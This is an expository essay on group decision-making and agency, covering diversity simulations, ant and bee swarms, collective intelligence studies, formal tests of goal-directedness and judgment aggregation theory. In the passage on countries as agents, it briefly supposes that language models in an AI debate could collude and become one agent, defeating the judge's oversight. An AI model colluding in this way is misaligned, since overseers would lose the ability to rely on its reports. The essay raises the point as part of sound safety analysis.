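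Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers (12 × 11 × 10) by the average value each reached alone, then compared a team of the ten best with teams of ten chosen at random. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until nobody could improve the result. The random teams reached about 94.5 on average, and the team of the best reached about 92.6. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

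Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that wherever one gets stuck, some other solver can make progress. If a big enough team is drawn at random from a very large population, then for each sticking point it almost certainly includes someone who can make progress, so the team reaches the best answer. The top performers in a very large draw, however, are mostly copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck at the same points.

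The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the random team succeeds and that the copies fail. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness in a search, which computer scientists already knew, and that nothing justifies using step sizes on a ring to model human diversity.

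The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulated teams' success, and that choosing members at random was only a way to get it. That year, Patrick Grim and colleagues showed that the result depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one position doesn't help predict the value of the next, so skill on one ring barely carries over to another. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values similar, skill carried over and teams of the best solvers could win.

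Thompson's criticism refutes the general claim that diversity beats ability, but the simulation still illustrates that ten people with the same blind spot are little better than one. The simulation also makes teamwork unusually easy, because every solver can see at once whether a new position is better, and the team moves only if it is. A team that starts with its best member therefore cannot do worse than that member alone, whereas a real committee can abandon a good answer after discussing it.

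### Ants alone and in colonies

Researchers can test ants on the same decision alone and in a colony. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) reports that an isolated worker will choose a nest and carry the young there by itself, as long as it has access to all the options. Nest choice therefore does not meet the most demanding of the three standards. Colonies can still handle bigger problems than lone ants and make fewer errors of certain kinds.

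One such error is a change of preference caused by an irrelevant option. A diner who prefers fish to steak has no reason to switch to steak because the menu also lists a worse steak. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that honeybees and hummingbirds make a similar switch when a poor source of nectar is added to two good ones. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave ants a difficult choice between two nests, with or without an unattractive third nest as a decoy. Isolated ants switched their preference between the two main nests after visiting the decoy, but whole colonies did not. The jury theorem does not explain this result. Averaging cancels random errors, but if every ant makes the same mistake, combining their choices makes the mistake more certain. Colonies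 can avoid it because most ants never see all three nests and so never make the misleading comparison.

In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt had lone ants and whole colonies choose between two nests or among eight, with half of the nests unsuitable in each case. Science News reports that lone ants facing eight nests chose a good one only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did equally well with two or eight, according to ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, while an isolated ant had to visit many more to cover the same options.

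Ant colonies choose between nests better than lone ants when the nests are hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference is obvious. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013) offered ants a dark nest and a brighter one, and varied the difference in light between them. On the easiest choices, lone ants picked the dark nest 90 per cent of the time and colonies 80 per cent, as Yong reports in *Madness of Crowds* (2013). A lone ant visits both nests and can hardly miss a large difference. In a colony, recruitment magnifies small differences in nest quality, but it can also magnify accidents of timing. Many ants may happen to find the bright nest early and start a move there before others can build support for the dark one.

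Colonies also decide differently from lone ants. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one, as expected if they were comparing them. Colonies took less time with two nests than with one. Their decision resembles a race in which each nest gathers support separately and the first to gather enough wins. With two nests in the race, the winner tends to finish sooner than either would on average alone. The colonies were no more accurate in this case, choosing the worse nest in about 18 per cent of trials, compared with about 16 per cent for lone ants.

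All these experiments compare colonies with typical ants in isolation, which is unnatural for a worker. None compares a colony with its own best ant. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a colony can outdo its ordinary members, but weaker evidence that it can outdo its best one.

### Quorum voting in honeybee swarms

A honeybee swarm faces a similar problem when it leaves its old hive. The swarm, which may contain 10,000 bees, hangs from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. A returning scout performs a waggle dance, repeated movements that indicate the direction and distance of a site. Scouts dance longer for better sites, and after a first visit to an excellent site a scout may repeat the movements 100 times or more. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and then dance for it too.

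Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described in American Scientist in 2006 how they worked out what ends the scouts' debate over a nest site. They took swarms to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and so no natural nest sites to compete with their boxes. When they offered two identical, excellent boxes, swarms took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both, which showed that consensus wasn't necessary. Swarms began preparing to take off once about 15 bees were at one box together. Because scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, about 150 were visiting that box in total.

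To test whether this quorum triggers the move, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side so that the scouts would spread out among them. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. The delay came from dividing the scouts among the boxes, not from a lack of interested scouts.

Swarms also chose well. When offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, the size bees prefer, they picked the large one in four out of five trials, even though scouts never found it first. Support for the large box grew faster than support for the others, and visits to the smaller boxes fell as that support grew. The quorum gives this process time to work, since a swarm that left after the first favourable report would depend on one scout's judgment. However, the experiments did not test how well a single bee would choose among the five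 boxes, so they do not show how much better a swarm chooses than its best scout.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Most comparisons between wholes and parts fail because the two never face the same task. A neuron, for example, never faces the problems that a brain does. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore calls for puzzles that can be scaled up or down, so that individuals and groups can attempt the same one. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2024) uses such a puzzle. Solvers had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only if they turn it in a particular sequence, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

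In the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, attempted the puzzle alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. They pulled the load because they mistook it for food. People attempted a larger copy alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some human groups were not allowed to talk or gesture and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants did.

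The success rates come from *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti's commentary on the paper. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Small groups eventually solved it about half the time, and large groups always did. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in under 13 attempts, compared with about 17 per cent of groups that could not talk and 75 per cent of groups that could.

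A simulation that reproduces the ants' behaviour suggests how large groups solve the puzzle. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a large group, one newcomer barely changes that direction, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening instead of wobbling back and forth. This is similar to solving a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The load's steady motion acts as a short-term memory that no single ant has. This is the clearest case here of a group with an ability that its members lack, although a few single ants also solved the puzzle.

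People in groups that could not talk tended to follow whoever pulled first, and so tried the most obvious moves. Talking helped, but not by much. The talking groups needed somewhat fewer attempts than individuals but spent a long time in discussion. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best. They apparently failed to identify and follow their most competent member. This was one spatial puzzle, without pen, paper or time to practise, so it is weak evidence of what human groups can do with better tools.

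### Are some groups generally more capable?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in their first study and predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer.

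The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups where no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the emotion test.

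The figure of 43 per cent makes the common factor sound stronger than it is. In the first study, scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, so with five tasks a common factor accounts for about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 per cent, of the variation. Five completely unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent by the same formula.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data in 2017 and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and they argued that a few groups that made little effort could have produced much of the pattern. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, except that one group in twenty didn't try and scored three standard deviations lower on every task, the correlation between tasks would be about 0.30, close to the value that Woolley and colleagues found. Also in 2017,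 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), in which Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, which how a group worked together predicted better than its members' skill did. With so many groups, the factor is unlikely to be a chance result, but differences in effort could affect a sample of any size. Woolley co-wrote both studies, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

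Even a well-established factor would not show that groups outperform their members, because it compares groups only with each other. Some groups could consistently outrank others even if every group did worse than its best member.

### When interaction helps

Copying ruins a majority vote, yet bees and ants influence each other constantly and choose well. List and colleagues explain how this is possible with a computer model of 200 scout bees and five sites, whose qualities are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. A scout that is not dancing will next dance for site *j* with probability

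(1 − *λ*)*π*ⱼ + *λf*ⱼ,

where *π*ⱼ is the chance of finding the site unaided, *f*ⱼ is the share of bees dancing for it, and *λ* measures how much scouts rely on dances. The scout inspects the site and dances for a time equal to its quality multiplied by a random error. In some runs, the scout might instead skip the inspection and dance for a time unrelated to quality.

Swarms chose reliably only if scouts followed others to a site and then judged it for themselves. When scouts ignored the dances, good sites did not attract enough extra attention. When scouts often copied a dance without inspecting the site, the swarm amplified whatever happened to be popular. In a simplified calculation, suppose every new recruit follows a dance, and dances for the best site last 10/9 as long as those for the second best. The ratio of support for the best site to support for the second best then grows by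 a ninth each round and nearly triples after ten. If the recruits copy without checking, both dances last equally long on average, and the ratio does not tend to grow.

Likewise, when one member of a human group finds the right answer, the group benefits only if the others can recognise it. *The more the merrier* tested this with two hard puzzles, each of which about 18 per cent of people could solve. A group of ten has about an 86 per cent chance of including someone who can solve such a puzzle. On one puzzle, 88 per cent of those who had failed to solve it accepted a correct solution, and 94 per cent rejected a wrong one. On the other, only 36 per cent accepted a correct solution and 45 per cent rejected a wrong one. If a group votes on proposed solutions to the second puzzle, the jury theorem works in reverse, so adding members makes the group more likely to reject the right answer.

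Interaction therefore adds most when a problem is too large for one member to examine, when members have different information or different blind spots, and when they check an option's quality for themselves before supporting it. It does harm when members copy conclusions, commit too early or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. It helps little when one member can see the whole problem and the options clearly differ in quality, as when lone ants chose between the dark and bright nests.

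These conditions rarely come about by accident. People designed majority voting, averaging and the relay rule of Hong and Page's teams. The procedures of ants and bees are unplanned but not accidental, because natural selection favoured colonies that found good nests and brought food home. The human groups that could talk in Dreyer's experiment came closest to organising themselves from scratch, and they did not match their best member.

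## What it takes for a system to have a goal

The groups described so far mostly worked on problems set by an experimenter or by natural selection, so their success is not evidence that they had goals of their own. Whether a group can have a goal depends on what having one involves, and philosophers have given two main answers. Some say a system has a goal if the goal explains its behaviour well enough. Others say something inside the system must also represent the goal.

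### Two accounts of goals

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if people can predict its behaviour reliably, and more usefully than by other methods, by taking what he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. One alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting the system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

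On the representational account, a system has a goal only if something inside it stands for the goal and guides its actions. List's three conditions for agency are representational, and so are the conditions for group agents that he developed with Philip Pettit. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed a mathematical version. They check whether a system's internal states change as beliefs about its surroundings should, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal.

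A river has no goal under either account. It reliably reaches the sea, but assuming that it wants to adds nothing to the explanation that water flows downhill. That fact also explains the exceptions, such as the Jordan, which ends in the Dead Sea. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's similar example of a falling stone. Assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly.

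Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. It can be described about equally simply by a rule, "if the room is too cold, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the room close to the chosen temperature", so neither description has a clear advantage. On the representational account, whether the thermostat has a goal depends on whether the dial setting represents a desired temperature or is just part of a switch.

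The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a new direction. When the concentration of certain chemicals is rising, it tumbles less often, so it tends to drift towards food. Chemical changes to its receptors serve as a memory of conditions a few seconds earlier. Taking the intentional stance, we can predict where the bacterium will end up by assuming that it wants food, but this assumption can also mislead us. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that these bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they cannot use as food. Although the bacterium keeps a record of recent conditions, it has no obvious internal representation of food.

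A traditional chess program fits both accounts. Its opponent can predict strong moves without tracing the calculations, and the program contains a representation of the board and a score that is highest for a win. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose Go moves without searching ahead, is a less clear case. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. But good play does not show whether anything in the network represents winning.

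Successfully predicting a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal also doesn't show that the goal is its own. We may predict a puppet's movements well by treating it as rational, but the goals belong to the puppeteer. The same problem arises with a company that does exactly what its founder wants.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The management consultant Stafford Beer took a behavioural view of organisations and coined the saying that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought it pointless to attribute to a system a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. Quality Digest quotes his advice that an observer should infer a system's purpose from its actions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. This adds a claim about the designers' intentions,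 which Beer's advice leaves out.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the saying in 2025 on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that it fails to distinguish a system's purpose from its failures and side effects. The purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure as many patients as it can, even if it cures only two-thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers.

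Many readers defended the claim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The best reply draws on the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that we discover a system's purpose by watching how it behaves over time. One reader added that some systems adapt when people push against them and keep moving towards the same outcome, even if nobody intended it. Alexander agreed that this makes sense for an undesigned system with no people in it. He also thought that outcomes nobody wants, such as arms races, were worth discussing, but he would not call them purposes.

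Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would choose the good effect without the bad one if it could. The bus company would presumably accept clean buses. Alexander liked the test but saw that it is hard to apply when the people in a system want different things. If a charity's donors and staff would happily stop paying its chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive would not, it is unclear what "the charity" would do.

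Alexander's own argument was that we can predict what a hospital will do by assuming its goal is to cure patients. It would probably adopt a cheap policy that raised its cure rate, but it would never adopt one to bring the rate back down to two-thirds. This argument is close to the intentional stance, and it suggests that a better version of Beer's saying would be that a system's purpose is whatever the system keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about.

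### Why a good fit proves nothing

Formal work on agency usually describes a goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises the function by choosing an action with the highest expected value. But any behaviour maximises some utility function. If every outcome is worth 5, every action is optimal, so even a rock lying still maximises utility. A less obvious example is a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else.

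In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a general version of this result. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and a belief about its surroundings, then checks whether it acts optimally given the two. Every system passes under some attribution, though possibly a trivial one. A stricter test, which requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one, still does not exclude the rock, because every system that behaves without randomness passes it under some attribution. McGregor and colleagues accept that one system can have many valid interpretations and leave open whether true agency requires anything more.

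To show that a goal is more than a redescription, an investigator therefore needs a stricter test than fit. Researchers have proposed several.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system could be a device, which follows a table that determines its action in each situation, or an agent, which acts to reach a goal but occasionally makes mistakes. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update them according to how well each explanation predicts the behaviour. Tailoring a goal to fit one path does little to raise the odds of the agent explanation, because its probability is spread over all the goals it allows.

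The test used a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
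| A slow route to a balloon that was hard to reach | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third path took 66 steps when 36 were enough, so a system can be an agent without being efficient. The results also depend on which explanations the observer allows. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device's when the researchers assumed that agents had only one goal, but like an agent's when they allowed occasional changes of goal.

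*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too limited to favour either explanation. The method also considers only what the system actually does, but behaviour can suit a goal by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

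Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

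The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and if it goes left, the chance is 30 per cent. An experimenter can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that switches to going left passes the test. It should also switch if the cheese stays usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

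The same method separates goals from means. The mouse cares about its position only because position determines whether it gets the cheese. If an experimenter breaks that connection, changes to the ice should no longer affect the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments identifies which parts of a system make decisions and what each is trying to achieve. Miehling and colleagues base their definition of agency on this test.

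A thermostat fails this test if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, because it will keep switching the machine on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI models trained by reinforcement learning. The model's policy is generally fixed after training, so it fails the test, while the training process passes. Similarly, a single bacterium would probably fail if the chemical it swims towards became poisonous, but a population that evolved to avoid the chemical would pass.

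The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Kenton and colleagues also report that when a person and a robot have the same utility function, their method wrongly classifies all the decisions of both as those of a single agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Both of these approaches classify a system as an agent or not, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the strength of the evidence that a system is pursuing a particular goal. They ask how much better than random guessing we can predict its actions if we assume that it has that goal. They do not assume that it pursues the goal perfectly. In the simplest case, their model gives each action a probability proportional to

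exp(*β* × expected utility of the action),

where *β* represents competence. At *β* = 0 the actions are random, and as *β* increases, the best action becomes more and more likely. The investigator chooses the *β* that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average log probability that the model gives to the actions taken, minus the average log probability from random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between the two moves gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. If the utility function is constant, the model gives both moves equal probability, so the score is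 zero whatever the mouse does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse would do so well or so badly by accident.

The other trick, a utility function that rewards whatever the system did, would still work if utility could depend directly on actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes, such as getting the cheese. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

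A test of the measure used a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. Scores fell as the system's moves became more random. They also fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. But when the method had to find the goal instead of being given it, the score stayed high. The system always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one it was supposed to have.

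The measure has practical limits. An investigator must be able to test different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for complex systems. A low score may mean only that the investigator measured the wrong outcome. A goal that fits the system's behavior in one environment may also fail to fit in another, because it was only correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal mechanisms could help with the last two problems, which gives the representational account a practical advantage even for someone who mainly wants good predictions.

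### When one agent can stand for many

Jørgensen and colleagues extend these tests to groups, although none was designed to show that several agents together form another agent. They describe a system by its variables, such as an action or a reward, and the rule that governs each one. A part of the system responds rationally to a utility function if, whatever the other rules are, its own rule gives the highest expected utility possible.

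Every part meets this condition if the utility function is constant, so the definition adds a second one. A non-trivial agent must also follow different rules under at least two settings of the other parts. Turning the heating on when the room gets cold does not count as a change of rule, because the thermostat is still following the same one. The second condition excludes anything with a fixed rule, but a part whose rule changed haphazardly would still qualify under a constant utility function. The investigator therefore also needs a utility function that excludes some behaviour.

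Jørgensen and colleagues then ask when a simple model with one agent faithfully summarises a detailed model with many. The two must agree about what happens when rules are changed, as well as about what normally happens. Suppose an investigator changes a rule in the detailed model, works out the result and translates it into the simple model's terms. Translating the change first and then working out the result in the simple model must give the same answer, for every change that the translation covers. In a strong summary, every possible change to the simple model's rules must also correspond to some change in the detailed one.

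The actor-critic method, in which the actor follows the critic's predictions of reward, meets this standard. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each leads to one of two states, also 0 and 1. Action *a* leads to state 1 with probability *s*ₐ, and the chance of a reward is *r*₀ in state 0 and *r*₁ in state 1. The critic's most accurate prediction for action *a* is then the expected reward,

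*q*ₐ = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁.

For example, action 0 might lead to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.7. If the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, the critic predicts a reward probability of 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

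For every combination of probabilities, the actor and critic together choose the action with the higher expected reward, exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would, although neither is maximising reward on its own. The critic does equally well if it correctly predicts a low reward, and the actor would follow the critic's predictions even if they were wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the one-agent model is a strong summary of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the same simplification, without showing why it was justified, to resolve a puzzle about incentives: a standard analysis can imply that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world, although in practice it clearly is.

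The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can represent changes to the world but not interference with the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions, the pair would stop responding to changes in reward, and the one-agent model could not represent what had happened.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents with the same goal may still fail to act as one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for each. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because either would lose by switching alone. Modeling them as one agent therefore gives the wrong answer, unless each chooses on the assumption that the other will respond with its own best choice. Whether the two form a collective agent thus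 depends on how they reason as well as on what they want.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result about when no new agency can appear. A strong summary cannot turn a set of parts into a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The rule that each of these parts follows is fixed, whatever happens to the other rules.
- The summary keeps all the distinctions in the information on which the parts act.

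The second condition is necessary because a summary that discards information can make a fixed rule seem to change. For example, a heater might come on below 18 degrees by day and below 15 degrees by night, so that at 16 degrees it is on by day and off by night. If a summary records the temperature but not the time, and more of the readings are later taken at night, the heater will seem less likely to come on at 16 degrees than before.

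The result applies to groups of simple devices with fixed settings. It is less reassuring about people, or about AI agents that revise their plans when circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first step towards a theory of when collective agency appears.

### Countries as voters and as agents

Most groups will fit a one-agent model only approximately. To measure how good the approximation is, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and every citizen weighed the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from total pollution worldwide. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating it as a single agent with its own utility function.

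The study compared three voting methods. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to encourage citizens to report their preferences honestly, then chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Median voting chooses the middle preference. The random dictator method lets a randomly selected citizen decide. The table gives each method's average error, summed over the five countries, and compares it with the error from predicting that pollution would not respond to the change in preferences.

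| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no response | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first method, the one-agent model is exactly right in theory, because the citizens' utility functions add up to a utility function of the same form for the country. The only error comes from estimating that function. By this standard the country is a collective agent, but its goal is just the sum of its citizens' preferences. Under the random dictator method, the country's choices reflect a different person's preferences each time, and the one-agent model does worse than predicting no response.

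The good results for the other two methods are less impressive than they look. The researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utility functions, and a flexible translation can account for much of the predictive accuracy. They also compared the model only with a constant prediction. An ordinary statistical model with no agents in it might have done as well.

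The approach also describes only settled behaviour, in which every agent is already responding to the others, so it does not cover groups whose members are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling. It requires a detailed causal model of the members, or at least the ability to experiment on them, and outsiders rarely have either for a real country or company.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying it to groups of language models but have not yet done so. One candidate is AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they could in effect become one agent with a different goal, and the judge could no longer rely on each to expose the other's errors.

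## Whether organisations are agents in their own right

Outsiders can rarely apply formal tests of agency to a real company or government. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit instead ask how organisations reach their judgments. They argue that an organisation that keeps its judgments consistent will sometimes hold views most of its members reject, and that this gives it a mind of its own.

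### Conditions for a group agent

List and Pettit hold groups to the same three conditions as any other agent. A group must have representations that respond to evidence, have goals, and act reliably on the basis of both. A shipping company could meet all three. Its staff update a record of freight rates every day, its board sets a profit target, and its managers redirect ships when rates change. Lacking a brain doesn't rule the company out, because the conditions concern what a system's states do, whatever they are made of.

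Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it copes with too few kinds of situation to count as an agent. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water act together and on purpose, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and these survive changes of staff. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, similarly treats people carrying furniture downstairs together as individuals acting jointly rather than as a group agent.

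### Three directors and a factory

Suppose that a company's three directors, Ann, Ben and Carla, agree to build a factory if and only if demand will grow (P) and the company can borrow cheaply (Q).

| Director | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben, for example, expects demand to grow but thinks borrowing will be expensive, so he rejects "P and Q". But if the board takes a majority vote on each statement, it accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", which is a contradiction. This happens because different majorities support P and Q, and only Ann belongs to both.

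Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, in which a court's verdict depends on whether the judges vote on the verdict itself or on the legal questions behind it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, point out that the votes need not happen at the same meeting. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide.

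### The impossibility theorem

It might seem that the board just needs a better voting rule. But List and Pettit proved that when two or more people have to judge P, Q and "P and Q", no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are complete, meaning that it accepts either each statement or its opposite. They are also consistent and include whatever follows logically from them.
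- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap judgments with each other, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The example of the three directors shows why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that statements with the same number of supporters must get the same result. P has two supporters, Q has two, and "not both P and Q" also has two, Ben and Carla, so the board must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which are also inconsistent.

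This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or any other threshold. Similar cases exist for every larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tie is enough, because a statement and its opposite then have equal support.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later theorems showing that relaxing a single condition helps little. If a group gives up anonymity but keeps the other conditions, the only rule left is dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one member's judgments. Even when no statement contains the word "and", majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the group has to judge three or more statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed.

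### The price of consistency

One way for the board to reach consistent judgments is to give up systematicity. In a premise-based decision, the board votes only on P and Q and derives its other judgments by logic. It accepts both statements and builds the factory, which overrules Ben and Carla, who form a majority against building.

The same method can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. List describes a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if he took a certain action, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and the court finds the defendant liable although no judge thinks he is.

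Members must also agree on which statements are the premises. A director who is already sure the factory would fail may treat that as a reason to doubt that demand will grow. The board could instead vote only on "P and Q" and reject the factory, but then it would have no settled view on whether demand or borrowing was the obstacle.

Other solutions have drawbacks too. The board could let its chair settle contradictions, but that gives the chair's opinion extra weight. It could also require more than a bare majority. With three statements to judge, a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions, but for three directors that means unanimity. Ann, Ben and Carla are not unanimous on any statement, so the board would have no view on any of them.

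Discussion may also bring the members' views closer together. Majority voting by an odd number of people introduces no inconsistency if they can stand in a row so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority judgments are as consistent as that person's. Ann, Ben and Carla cannot be arranged in this way.

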